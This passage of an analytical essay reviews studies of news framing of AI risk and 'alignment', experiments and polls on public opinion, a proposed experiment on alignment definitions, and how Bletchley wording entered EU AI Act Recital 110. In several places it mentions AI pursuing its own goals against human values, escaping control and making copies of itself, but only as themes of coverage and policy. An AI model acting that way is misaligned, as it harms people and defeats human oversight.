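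Allaham and colleagues also found political language in the coverage. Right-leaning outlets worried that AI would be made "woke", and left-leaning ones that it would spread far-right conspiracy theories. These disputes belong to the values framing, although they fall under misuse or discrimination in the coding scheme. The phrases in the paper come from GPT-4o's summaries of the articles, so some of the wording may be the model's rather than the journalists', which makes the study a poor source for tracing how particular expressions spread.

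*Method, Mind, and Morality* analyzes by far the largest collection of texts: 371,312 newspaper articles from January 2018 to June 2024, and 1.39 million posts by verified Twitter accounts up to April 2023. The researchers kept only the part of each newspaper article within two sentences of a term such as "artificial intelligence" or "chatbot", about 84 words on average. A program then placed words used in similar contexts close together in a mathematical space and looked for recurring groups of words. The researchers labeled each group and called the groups atomic frames, meaning building blocks from which people assemble larger views.

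Several of the groups concern risk. Bias and job replacement appear in both the newspapers and the tweets. The newspaper groups also include misinformation, dystopia and "X-risk Campaigns", whose nearest words include "doomsday" and "autonomous weapons". The Twitter groups include "Existential Risk", whose nearest words include "take over", "singularity" and "wipe out". Another newspaper group is labelled "Risks", and its nearest words are "risks associated", "pitfalls" and "potential risks". This looks like the same unspecified worry that Ryazanov and colleagues found by a different method.

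The paper lists only a selection of the groups, so the absence of alignment from the list does not show that newspapers ignored the subject. The paper does discuss "alignment" at some length, but it means frame alignment, a term from the sociology of social movements for the fit between a way of describing an issue and the interests of the people a movement hopes to recruit. A keyword search would wrongly count the paper as being about AI alignment.

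The researchers also interviewed 57 people who work in AI, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023. When they asked who was responsible for harms such as bias, the most common answer was the data. One interviewee said a computer is only as biased as the data put into it. This answer matches the control framing, in which flawed training is the cause. The 2021 interviews took place before ChatGPT was released, so people in the industry evidently did not need newspaper glossaries to form this view.

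### Who is quoted

A reporter who has to explain an unfamiliar term will often ask somebody, and the answer may depend on who is asked. In the 208 articles that Vicsek and colleagues coded, 155 quoted someone from a company. Another 134 quoted a researcher or other expert outside business, 35 a politician or government source, 32 a former company employee and just 8 an activist. (Many articles quoted several kinds of people.)

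Vicsek and colleagues also checked whether articles quoted people with a stake in the AI product under discussion, including both businesspeople and university researchers who described their own inventions. Four out of five articles quoted such people.

| People quoted | Articles | Mostly benefits | Mostly costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people with a stake in the product | 52 | 71% | 21% |
| People with a stake and others | 115 | 46% | 32% |
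| Nobody with a stake | 41 | 12% | 71% |

The pattern is strong, but it does not prove that the sources determined the tone. A reporter covering a product launch will naturally call the developer, while one investigating a wrongful arrest may find that the developer won't talk. Journalists can also disagree with their sources. Of the New York Times articles that quoted only people with a stake, 38 per cent still emphasised costs, because the reporters added their own criticism. The figure at the Wall Street Journal was 7 per cent.

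Ryazanov and colleagues found that articles contained more quotations and more references to leaders after ChatGPT's release. The "Statement" frame's share of all frames grew by nearly 40 per cent, and the share of "Leadership", which covers chief executives, heads of government and lawmakers, grew by about 70 per cent. They conclude that ChatGPT seems to have worsened an older problem, the dominance of industry's point of view. Their figures don't quite support this, because they did not identify the speakers and the "Leadership" frame does not separate business leaders from politicians. That distinction matters because, among the earlier American articles, drawbacks predominated in 63 per cent of those that quoted politicians but in only 30 per cent of those that quoted companies.

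Coverage also relied on a small group of experts and journalists. Earlier research that Ryazanov and colleagues cite found that ten scholars received 70 per cent of the media space given to AI academics in the United States and Britain. Cade Metz wrote roughly 200 of the 3,098 articles in the baseline study. One specialist's usual explanation of a term could therefore reach many readers, and the same few experts may have supplied definitions to reporters, companies and officials.

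### Why some studies find alarm and others caution

Ryazanov and colleagues describe coverage that was becoming more cautious "and even alarmist". Vicsek and colleagues describe coverage with "a cautious tone" that kept to everyday uses of AI. These findings look contradictory partly because the papers use "cautious" in different senses. Ryazanov and colleagues use it to mean worried about what AI might do, while Vicsek and colleagues use it to mean unwilling to believe large promises about AI.

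The studies also covered different periods and outlets. Their periods overlap only in June 2022, and they share no outlets because Ryazanov and colleagues excluded sites behind a paywall, while Vicsek and colleagues studied only three elite newspapers. Both studies could be right, since the elite American press may have been restrained in 2021–22 and popular websites may have become more alarmed in 2023.

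| Study | Articles | Period | What the coders recorded | Where alignment would fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicsek and colleagues | 208 | July 2021 – June 2022 | Costs, benefits, hype and sources | Perhaps "unforeseen risk" |
| Ryazanov and colleagues | 5,846 | May 2022 – May 2023 | Danger frames in sentences about AI | Several frames, or none |
| Allaham and colleagues, 27 countries | 16,312 with harms | January 2022 – October 2024 | Types of harm | Existential risks |
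| Allaham and colleagues, six countries | 12,385 with harms | January 2022 – October 2024 | Types of harm | Safety, failures and limitations |
| *Method, Mind, and Morality* | 371,312 | January 2018 – June 2024 | Groups of related words | No group listed |

The way a study codes articles can change its results even when the articles are nearly the same. In the two studies by Allaham and colleagues, the category that includes misalignment accounts for about 7 per cent of the articles that mention harms in one and 19 per cent in the other. The second study covers fewer countries, but most of the difference probably comes from what else each study put in the category. A writer could use the first figure to argue that the press neglected the dangers of advanced AI, or the second to argue the opposite.

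Studies of the period after ChatGPT's release disagree. Vicsek and colleagues mention a 2023 preprint in which Karanouh argues that positive coverage still predominated. Danger frames could have become more common even while coverage remained favourable on balance. The studies of harms in 2022–2024 pool the whole period, so their main results do not show whether existential risk was becoming more or less prominent. Allaham and colleagues describe a proportion when they write that the news was more concerned with tangible risks than with superintelligence. Ryazanov and colleagues describe a trend driven largely by fraud and vague worry, so the two accounts conflict less than "alarmist" might suggest.

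### How much coverage mentioned alignment

None of these studies can show whether the control framing dominated, partly because of how they were designed. A search for harms will pick up an article about misaligned AI wiping out humanity, but it will miss a sentence that defines alignment as tweaking a chatbot, because that sentence describes no harm. The studies therefore detect the catastrophe framing better than the control framing, and a low count of technical definitions extracted from their results would be weak evidence that such definitions were rare.

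The word "alignment" may have been uncommon in news coverage of AI. Allaham and colleagues chose 40 search terms that seemed relevant from frequent phrases in New York Times articles about AI and in reports of AI failures. The terms include "reinforcement learning" and "predictive policing" but not "alignment". This is weak evidence, because "alignment" would have been a bad search term that also brought in articles about car wheels and party politics. The share of articles that mentioned AGI, 1.9 per cent, may be a better guide, because AGI is also a specialist term that the big laboratories use about their own work. It would be a little surprising if "alignment" had appeared much more often.

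Researchers could make the missing count without much difficulty. They would need AI articles from 2022 to 2024 from both popular sites and paywalled newspapers, since existing studies have tended to cover one or the other. They would search for "alignment", "misaligned" and phrases such as "aligned with human values", then remove by hand the articles that used these words in other senses. For each remaining article, coders would record whether the writer explained the term, which of the four framings the explanation used, who supplied the explanation and whether the writer accepted it. They would also need to look for articles that described the problem without naming it, as Cade Metz's report on jailbreaks did.

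Researchers should break the results down by month and outlet so that others can compare the dates with those of laws and company documents. Ryazanov and colleagues removed 4,827 complete or near duplicates, which is sensible for studying how journalists write. But a study of influence should count reprints, because a definition that 50 sites copy reaches more readers than one that appears once.

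If alignment appeared about as often as AGI, the 5,846 articles that Ryazanov and colleagues collected would contain roughly 115 mentions. If every mention explained the term, coders could estimate the share using the control framing to within about nine percentage points. Many would not explain it, so the real margin would be wider. At the same rate, the newspaper collection behind *Method, Mind, and Morality* would contain more than 7,000 mentions, and coders could estimate the share to within five points by reading a random sample of 400.

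Some of this work may already be done. In the six-country study, GPT-4o sorted harms into narrow categories, which the researchers then combined. One of the narrow categories was AI "pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values". Publishing the figure for that category would show how often the news reported misalignment as a danger, but it would leave out articles that presented alignment as a routine part of making a chatbot.

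## Experiments and polls on public views of AI risk

Experiments that randomly assign texts to readers can show how reading affects people's opinions, which article counts cannot. So far, alarming texts have made people somewhat more alarmed, and whole articles seem to have had a larger effect than single sentences. No experiment described here compared definitions of alignment, so the results are mainly useful for judging how large an effect a definition could have had.

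### Headlines about extinction

Some critics say talk of extinction distracts people from AI's present harms. Between February and June 2024, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested that claim in three experiments with 10,800 people, 9,300 of them in the United States and the rest in Britain, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They registered their hypotheses beforehand, which makes it harder to pick out favorable results later.

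One group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to human existence. A second group read five about immediate harms, a third read five about benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that writing quality would not differ between groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how significant they would be.

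The headlines about extinction raised concern about extinction. On a five-point scale, people who had read them rated AI's capability of causing existential harm 0.28 points higher than the control group did in the first experiment, and 0.25 points higher in the third. On a ten-point version of the question, the increase was 0.31 points, but it was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

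Concern about immediate harms did not fall consistently. In the first experiment, reading about extinction raised ratings of AI's capability of causing immediate harm by 0.18 points. The best evidence of distraction came from the second experiment, in which people rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this result just missed the usual threshold for significance after correction. In the third, the same rating was 0.11 points higher, well within the range of chance. Judging from the published p-value, the true effect was probably between a fall of 0.2 points and a rise of 0.4, so a fall as large as the one in the second experiment looks unlikely, though a small one is possible.

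In the third experiment, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that immediate harms were more likely, whichever headlines they had read. They rated the impact of the two kinds of harm about equally.

Separate ratings are a fairly weak test of whether long-term risks distract people from present ones, because a person can rate every risk as serious, while newspapers and parliaments have limited time. Hoes and Gilardi also collected rankings, which force a choice, but based their conclusion on the ratings. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes stated the finding more modestly than the title of the Hoes and Gilardi paper does, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large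 Language Models* (2026) accepts the result as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

These experiments suggest that worrying more about extinction from AI doesn't make people worry less about bias and job losses. Newspapers that defined alignment as a defence against extinction therefore probably drew little worry away from these present harms, and the control framing, which defined it as tweaking a product, probably did little to protect concern about them by leaving extinction out. The control framing may have kept worry about catastrophe slightly lower than it would otherwise have been.

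### Whole articles and single sentences

Another experiment, in May 2024, used mock news articles. Its 3,165 American participants all read a one-sentence definition of AI as the ability of computers to learn and act like humans. One group read nothing more, a second read a 426-word article about AI's benefits, and a third read a 405-word article about its risks. Both articles covered the same topics. On education, for instance, the benefits article described personalised teaching, while the risks article warned that students might never learn to write.

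The gloomy article lowered people's expectations of AI's effect on jobs, health care, public safety, education and the quality of life by 0.80 points on a seven-point scale. The hopeful article raised them by 0.40 points. The gloomy article also cut support for developing AI by 0.67 points and raised support for federal regulation by 0.21 points. It made people more likely to agree that scientists should understand all the problems before releasing more AI, and a little less confident that science solves problems without creating new ones.

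The hopeful article, with more than 400 words of good news about AI, had no significant effect on support for regulation, although the researchers had predicted that it would reduce it. Critics of the control framing fear that reassuring language weakens the case for law. The result is only indirect evidence on that point, because good news about AI differs from a technical account of its dangers, but it suggests that a short reassuring definition would have been unlikely to reduce support for regulation.

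The effects may be somewhat exaggerated. The researchers removed anybody who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, which left 1,330 people in the control group but only 829 and 877 in the other two. If the groups began at similar sizes, the experiment partly compared patient readers with a control group that included less patient ones. Each article also made many points, as the researchers acknowledged, so nobody can tell which of them changed people's minds.

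*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, an experiment from before ChatGPT, used texts closer in length to a glossary entry. Some participants read one sentence about AI making people safer and solving the world's problems. Others read that it would disrupt lives and "could spell the end of humanity". Support for developing AI was 59 per cent among those who read the first sentence, 55 per cent among those who read the second and 58 per cent among those who read neither. Pictures, including menacing robots from films, did not influence opinions. The sentence about the end of humanity moved support by three points, so a sentence about tweaking a chatbot would presumably have moved it by less.

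In a German experiment with 862 people, readers of a news-style article trusted AI more when the article described it in technical, machine-like terms than in humanlike ones. Hou and colleagues had found little or no immediate effect of humanlike language on American readers. Neither result supports the idea that humanlike wording makes the public trust AI, but the two don't settle whether technical wording reassures people.

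### Tests by people with a case to make

The Seismic Foundation, an advocacy body that wants the public to put pressure on policymakers over AI, has also tested messages. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that the foundation and its partners ran on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. The team wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four of the messages and chose the one most likely and the one least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition.

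Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by messages about children. Messages about existential risk came last overall, and were worst or second worst in most demographic groups.

This method ranks messages against each other without measuring whether any of them changed an opinion, so the last-place message might have persuaded many people, or the first-place one hardly anybody. Each theme had only three messages, so one odd message could lower the average, as a mental-health message about an AI therapist did. Trippenbach and colleagues had reason to hope for this result, since their paper argues that campaigners should talk about jobs and children. Still, the result agrees with that of Hoes and Gilardi, who were not planning a campaign and found that immediate harms seem more real to people.

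A survey at Harvard in March 2026 suggested the opposite, but its audience was very different. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the results. Nate Soares, one of the paper's two authors, was also the speaker at the event. He is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book under discussion. He spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then put questions and counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked more questions.

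Of the roughly 180 people in the room, 89 completed the survey both before and after the event. They estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies went largely unimpeded. The median estimate was about 50 per cent before the event and 70 per cent after it, but this overstates the change because the survey offered only seven ranges and the median moved up by one. The mean rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent, and 61 per cent of respondents gave the same answer both times.

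Those who knew least about the subject changed most. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised it and two lowered it. If beginners are easier to persuade, newspaper readers in 2023 may have been easy to persuade, since nearly all of them were beginners. But 15 people are too few to establish this, and they had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title. There was no control group, and as Kestin and Soares acknowledge, people who have just listened to a speaker may feel pressure to agree.

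### Defining AI for the public

The closest thing to a test of definitions concerns the term "AI" itself. The FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) advises advocates to define AI as a computer process for finding patterns in large amounts of data, and to add that it isn't aware or conscious in the way people are.

The FrameWorks Institute began with a pilot, according to its methods supplement. In the pilot, 250 people rated nine statements about AI, read one of five definitions, and rated the statements again. Their understanding improved, and 21 per cent said their understanding had changed. Because everyone read some version of the pattern-finding definition, part of the improvement may have come from answering the same questions twice. Three larger experiments followed between July 2022 and March 2023, with 7,867 people and control groups that read nothing.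 The first included two definitions on their own.

The institute reports that the pattern-finding definition made people less likely to think of AI as conscious. The definition alone did not seem enough to teach them that AI can be biased, which they learned from longer explanations of where data comes from.

In the FrameWorks Institute's interviews and focus groups, participants who had argued that AI thinks for itself and might one day "take over" seemed reassured when they read that AI has no consciousness, and the conversation moved on. The institute treats this as a success because it regards fear of a takeover as a misconception that crowds out discussion of biased data. A researcher who worries about catastrophe would object that the reassurance is false, because Bostrom's argument about a capable system with a harmful goal doesn't require the system to be conscious.

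The institute also warns that its definition might strengthen the belief that AI is objective and free of error. This gives some support to the suspicion that a technical definition both calms people about catastrophe and hides bias. But the evidence comes from small group discussions, including six sessions with six people each, and the point about bias is a caution rather than a finding. Participants also came away with a stronger sense that humans could decide how to use AI. People who feel that way might well want more regulation, so those who become less afraid of a takeover won't necessarily want to leave everything to engineers.

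### Concern in the polls, 2021 to 2026

The best series of polls comes from the Pew Research Center, which has asked Americans every year since 2021 whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) gives the results, and the survey's full tables (Pew Research Center, 2026) give the dates. The last column of the table, on ChatGPT, comes from separate Pew surveys reported in *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026).

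| Survey | More concerned than excited | The same, ages 18–29 | More excited than concerned | Have used ChatGPT, same year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 31% | 18% | – |
| December 2022 | 38% | 29% | 15% | – |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 42% | 10% | 18% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 39% | 11% | 23% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 47% | 10% | 34% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 55% | 9% | 44% |

Pew changed the wording of the ChatGPT question in 2026, so the last figure is not strictly comparable with the others.

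Nearly all the rise in concern among adults as a whole happened between December 2022 and August 2023, the same period as the surge in news coverage that Ryazanov and colleagues measured. Their count stops in May 2023, so it can't show whether coverage also leveled off when concern later did.

The same eight months also included the pause letter, the statement on extinction, the release of GPT-4, and most people's first conversation about ChatGPT with someone they knew. Any of these could have raised concern without newspaper coverage, but newspapers reported all of them, so a poll can't separate the effect of the coverage from the effects of the events.

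The figures do make it less likely that the rise in concern in 2023 came from people using ChatGPT themselves. Only 18 per cent of adults had used it that year, while the share who were mainly concerned about AI rose by 14 percentage points. For use of the chatbot to explain the whole rise, more than three-quarters of users would have had to become mainly concerned, and nobody else could have changed their mind. Most of the newly concerned had probably heard about AI from other people, such as journalists, relatives or strangers on social media. This makes it more plausible that news coverage mattered in general, but doesn't show whether its definitions of alignment did.

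Personal experience is a more likely explanation for the later rise in concern among young adults. Concern among adults under 30 rose from 39 per cent in 2024 to 55 per cent in 2026, while the national figure barely changed. Younger adults also use chatbots more. In a 2026 Pew survey, 57 per cent of adults under 50 said they used ChatGPT, compared with 28 per cent of older adults. The share of adults under 30 who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 61 to 73 per cent in two years. In a poll reported in Axios' *AI optimism fades among young adults* (2026), about 27 per cent of Americans aged 18 to 34 believed that they or somebody they knew had lost a job because of AI. Many of them may be mistaken about the reason, but a friend's layoff probably influences them more than a published definition of AI terms. Employers have also become a source of opinions about AI, as 38 per cent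 of employed adults now use chatbots for some of their work.

Surveys that compare individuals also suggest that the media play a limited role. Li, Zheng and Xu (2025), in *Ingredients of "a confusing cocktail"*, surveyed 981 Americans and found that trust predicted opinions of AI best, followed by how people cope with a perceived threat from it, then media use, then knowledge. Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025), in *Trust, experience, and innovation*, list experience with a chatbot such as ChatGPT among the main factors associated with concern. According to *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists* (2025), the media people follow predict their views of climate science much better than their views of AI. Perhaps each outlet's audience had not yet settled on a shared view of AI. These findings are correlations, and people who already distrust AI may choose different news.

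A single poll question can also mislead. In a 2025 Ipsos poll, 42 per cent of Americans said that AI's benefits outweighed its costs and 41 per cent said the reverse, while half of Pew's respondents that year were mainly concerned. The blogger secondraven, in *What Do People Really Think About AI*, argues that the answers depend on what people take "AI" to mean. The two polls also asked different questions, and a person can think AI is worth having and still feel more concerned than excited. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI*, a review of such polls, finds mixed evidence on whether people lean towards hope or worry, and on how this is changing. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2022) found mixed views before most people had heard of ChatGPT, and the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found them again in a survey of 2,519 people in October 2025. The jump in Pew's series is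 real, but the series measures only whether people feel concerned or excited about AI "in daily life".

That phrase probably makes people think of work and privacy before extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues report that around 60 per cent of people in various polls say they are concerned about losing control of AI, and that this share has held steady. They also found that Google searches for "AI extinction" peaked when the Center for AI Safety published its statement in May 2023, but stayed very low throughout and hardly changed with the Bletchley Park summit that November. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until news of suicides linked to chatbots spread in August 2025. Search data measures interest only roughly and doesn't measure opinion, but it fits the experiments, which suggest that people notice warnings of extinction but respond more strongly to risks closer to their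 own lives.

In February 2026, Gottfried and colleagues found that about six in ten Americans lacked confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly. They also found that 67 per cent had little or no confidence in the government to regulate it, up from 62 per cent in 2024. If news definitions had taught the public that AI risk was a technical matter for companies to fix, people should have become fairly confident in the companies. The control framing may have had some effect that other events then outweighed, but these figures provide no evidence of one.

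### Whether people know the word

Pollsters seem not to have asked the public whether they know the word "alignment" or what they think it means, though several have asked about the ideas behind it.

The answers depend heavily on how much the question suggests to respondents. Kestin and Soares cite a YouGov poll of 1,001 American voters from July 2023, in which 70 per cent agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The question itself mentioned extinction, presented AI as a possible cause, and compared the risk with pandemics and nuclear war. The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that tries to raise awareness of such dangers, instead asks people to list the three events they think most likely to cause human extinction within a hundred years, and counts anyone who mentions AI, robots or computers. It reported the result in a post titled *24% of the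 US public is now aware of AI xrisk*. With samples of about 300, that figure could easily be five points too high or too low. Even so, far more people will agree that AI might end humanity than will mention it unprompted.

Other surveys have asked about values. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) asked 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic experts to rate short scenarios about the future of AI. Each person rated 15 scenarios from a set of 71 that included "AI acts according to moral concepts" and "AI considers humans as a threat". The first is close to the values framing and the second to the catastrophe framing. Across the whole set, experts saw less risk and more benefit than the public did. A survey like this can record what people hope or fear AI will do even if they don't know the field's vocabulary, but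 it can't show how readers understand the word "alignment" in a headline.

*Meta alignment education*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the only attempt to ask people about the concepts directly. It was informal, and the writer questioned only acquaintances. One guessed that a machine's "utility function", the quantity it tries to maximise, was the purpose coded into it. The writer thought this a fairly good answer but objected that it assumed people write the purpose in and so control it, an assumption that resembles the control framing. All the respondents had heard the writer talk about AI before, so their answers do not show what other people believe.

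### An experiment on the definition of alignment

None of these experiments varied the definition of alignment. Such an experiment would not be hard to design and may already exist, but we know of none.

Participants would read a 200-word news story about an invented company that has spent six months "aligning" a new chatbot before releasing it. Only one 24-word sentence would differ between groups. For a fourth group, that sentence would be about the company's offices, leaving "aligning" unexplained.

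| Group | Sentence in the story |
|---|---|
| Control framing | Alignment means adjusting an AI system in training so that its answers match what its developers want, such as refusing to write offensive jokes. |
| Values framing | Alignment means deciding which human values an AI system should follow, and whose, when people disagree about what it ought to say or do. |
| Catastrophe framing | Alignment means making sure that AI systems more capable than people do not pursue goals of their own that could end in human extinction. |
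| No definition | A sentence about where the company has its offices. |

The experiment would compare the control framing with each of the other three. The comparison with the values framing matters most because neither of those two sentences mentions a disaster. The catastrophe sentence contains the word "extinction", which the earlier experiments suggest would frighten people a little.

The main outcome would be agreement, on a seven-point scale, with the statement "AI companies can deal with the risks of AI by improving their own products". This item addresses the suspicion about the control framing, which concerns the remedy people have in mind more than how afraid they are. Participants would also rate the likelihood of immediate and existential harms, using Hoes and Gilardi's questions so the results could be compared. They would say whether they supported particular laws, such as letting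 citizens sue companies whose AI causes harm, which the FrameWorks Institute has already used as a survey item. Last, they would explain in their own words what the company had done to its chatbot. If people who read different definitions gave the same explanation, the definition would not have registered, and the other results would need little discussion.

Before seeing the story, participants would tick the AI terms they knew from a list that included "alignment" and one invented term, which would identify people who claim to know terms they don't. The answers would supply the missing poll. Researchers could also analyze people new to the word separately, since they are the closest match in 2026 to newspaper readers in early 2023. The researchers would ask the main questions again two weeks later, because an effect that disappears by then is unlikely to have shaped public opinion.

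The number of participants depends on the smallest effect worth finding. In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, five headlines moved a five-point rating by about 0.25 points. If such ratings have a standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely answers are spread) of about 1.2, that is an effect of 0.2 standard deviations. One sentence in the middle of a story should do less, so suppose it does half as much, 0.1 standard deviations. The usual formula for comparing the averages of two groups is

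n = 2 × (z₁ + z₂)² ÷ d²

Here n is the number of people in each group and d is the size of the effect in standard deviations. The value of z₁ depends on the risk of a false positive that the researchers accept, and is 2.39 if they split the usual 5 per cent among three comparisons. The value of z₂ depends on the chance they want of detecting a real effect, and is 0.84 for an 80 per cent chance. For an effect of 0.1 standard deviations, n = 2 × 3.23² ÷ 0.1², or about 2,100 people in each group and 8,400 in all. If a quarter of participants failed to return after two weeks, the researchers would need to start with 2,800 in each group, or 11,200 in all.

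That is only slightly more than Hoes and Gilardi recruited. An experiment of this size would be informative even if it found no effect, because it would measure the difference between two definitions' effects to within about 0.06 standard deviations. With only 300 people in each group, the margin would be about 0.16, so researchers could easily miss a real effect and conclude that definitions don't matter.

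## Where the wording of AI laws and declarations came from

On 1 November 2023, at Bletchley Park in England, 28 countries and the European Union agreed on the UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They recognised substantial risks from deliberate misuse of AI and from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The EU's AI Act, which became law the following year, has the same ten words in Recital 110, as published on the European Commission's website. Few phrases about alignment can be traced so clearly into a law, so this one is a good test of whether drafters took their wording from the news.

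### Copied words as evidence

Matching wording is the main evidence that one document borrowed from another, but it is convincing only when no older text could have been the source for both. Mistakes are especially useful, as the misplaced definition in the FINN Partners glossary was.

The method misses anything a drafter paraphrased. Drafts also circulate privately, so the earliest published use of a phrase may not be its first use. A drafter can also copy a phrase but use it with a different meaning.

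### Dating the phrase in the AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, settled its position in December 2022. The European Parliament followed in June 2023 with a text that was the first to include the term "foundation model", according to Tech Policy Press' *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?* (2023). Digital Watch's *EU AI Act* sets these three versions side by side, and none of the three mentions alignment with human intent.

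Negotiations over the most powerful models nearly failed in November 2023. Germany, France and Italy, under pressure from their own AI companies, wanted the industry to regulate itself through a code of conduct, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023). The Commission then offered a weaker compromise. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a negotiating paper dated 28 November, contains compromise rules for models that pose "systemic risk", but no recital explaining what those risks are. Several notes in the paper mark recitals that had yet to be written.

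The European Commission's *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), a draft of 6 December, contains the missing recital, including the phrase from Bletchley. The drafters therefore probably added the recital in those eight days, about a month after the summit. The draft marks its changes from an earlier "v2", so the Commission may have written the recital slightly sooner without sharing it. Negotiators reached a political agreement on 8 December.

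The recital hardly changed after that. The final version replaces "devote attention" with "pay attention" and drops "otherwise harmful content" from the list of risks. The recital credits "international approaches" with identifying the need to consider these risks, but does not name those approaches.

### Two sources for one recital

The phrase about alignment is the first item in a list of dangers. Most of the other items resemble items on a list in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, a set of voluntary commitments that leading AI companies made in July 2023.

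| Danger | White House, July 2023 | Recital 110 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | "weapons development, design, acquisition, or use" | "weapons development, design acquisition, or use" |
| Cyberattacks | "the ways in which systems can aid vulnerability discovery, exploitation, or operational use" | "the ways in vulnerability discovery, exploitation, or operational use can be enabled" |
| Use of tools | "the capacity to control physical systems" | "the capacity to control physical systems and interfere with critical infrastructure" |
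| Self-copying | "make copies of themselves" | "making copies of themselves" |
| Alignment | Absent | "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" |

The recital's version drops the comma between "design" and "acquisition", and its words about cyberattacks are no longer grammatical. Somebody seems to have reworked an existing list in a hurry. Both mistakes appear in the draft of 6 December and remain in the law.

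The list probably reached Brussels through the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, which the G7 published on 30 October 2023. The White House had promised in July to work with allies on such a code. The G7 code adds to the White House list the danger that one event might start a chain reaction affecting "an entire city, an entire domain activity or an entire community". Recital 110 ends with the same words.

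The drafters appear to have put the Bletchley phrase in front of the G7's list. The EU takes part in the G7 and had joined the Bletchley Declaration, so its officials already had both texts and did not need news coverage to find them.

### From "values and intentions" to "intent"

British officials had been using similar language for weeks before the summit. In September 2023 Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, warned the United Nations of "misuse, misadventure, or misalignment with human objectives", as UN News (2023) reported. The UK Government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), an introduction for the public, reduced these to two dangers, misuse and loss of control. It linked loss of control to advanced systems that people would want to be "aligned with our values and intentions". A government press release of late October, *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks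 seriously*, used nearly the same phrase, "our intentions or values".

The UK Government's *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper*, published with that press release, defined alignment in its glossary as making sure that a system's goals and behaviour are "in line with human values and intentions". The Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries later agreed to, refers to "intent" but does not contain the word "values".

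The negotiators have not explained why the declaration refers to human intent rather than values. One likely reason is that China, Saudi Arabia, France and the United States could more easily agree that a machine should do what people intend than agree on whose values it should follow. The declaration's standard of success was closer to the control framing, but its view of the stakes was not, since three sentences later it warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm". This passage could not have come from CNET's definition of alignment as tweaking a product.

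The declaration is also vaguer than the papers behind it. One summit session was titled "Risks from Loss of Control over Frontier AI", according to the UK Government's *AI Safety Summit 2023 roundtable chairs' summaries* (2023). The declaration refers to "issues of control", which could mean anything from a chatbot that ignores an instruction to a machine that nobody can switch off. "Human intent" is just as vague because, as in most of the news glossaries, the wording doesn't specify which humans.

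The discussion paper had been more careful on this point. It described preventing unintended goals as an unsolved research problem, and added that even a technical solution would leave difficulties because people's values vary so widely. It also called biased models "a kind of alignment problem", and gave recommendation algorithms and faulty medical software as examples of misaligned systems already causing harm. British officials therefore had a broad account of alignment that connected it to present harms as well as to catastrophe, but very little of that account fitted into one clause of a diplomatic text.

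AI companies had also been writing about "human intent". OpenAI announced in August 2022 that it wanted advanced AI to be "aligned with human values and follow human intent". In July 2023, when it set up a team to work on systems much smarter than people, it again asked how to make such systems follow human intent. Both statements came before the Bletchley summit, to which OpenAI sent representatives. But "human intent" is an ordinary phrase, and a civil servant shortening "human values and intentions" could easily have arrived at it without reading anything by OpenAI.

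There is a more direct link to the research community. Paul Christiano, whose definition of "intent aligned" was the best known of the narrow definitions, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio joined the advisory board of the British government's Frontier AI Taskforce in September 2023. British officials could therefore ask the people who had shaped the term and had little need to rely on a glossary, though this does not show that either adviser suggested the phrase.

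### From the declaration to the newspapers

The press repeated the phrase within hours. Meyer (2023) wrote in the Fortune newsletter *The Bletchley Declaration is no game changer* on 1 November that the text discussed the importance of "alignment with human intent". Silicon UK's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) quoted the whole sentence, and IT-Online's *World leaders agree to drive responsible AI* (2023) reprinted that part of the declaration for readers in South Africa. Das (2023), in *What is the Bletchley Declaration from UK's Global AI Safety Summit* for the Indian site Firstpost, summarised the agreement as a plan to regulate AI in a way that "aligns AI systems with human intent". This overstated the agreement, because the countries had promised to study the risks but had not agreed on any regulation.

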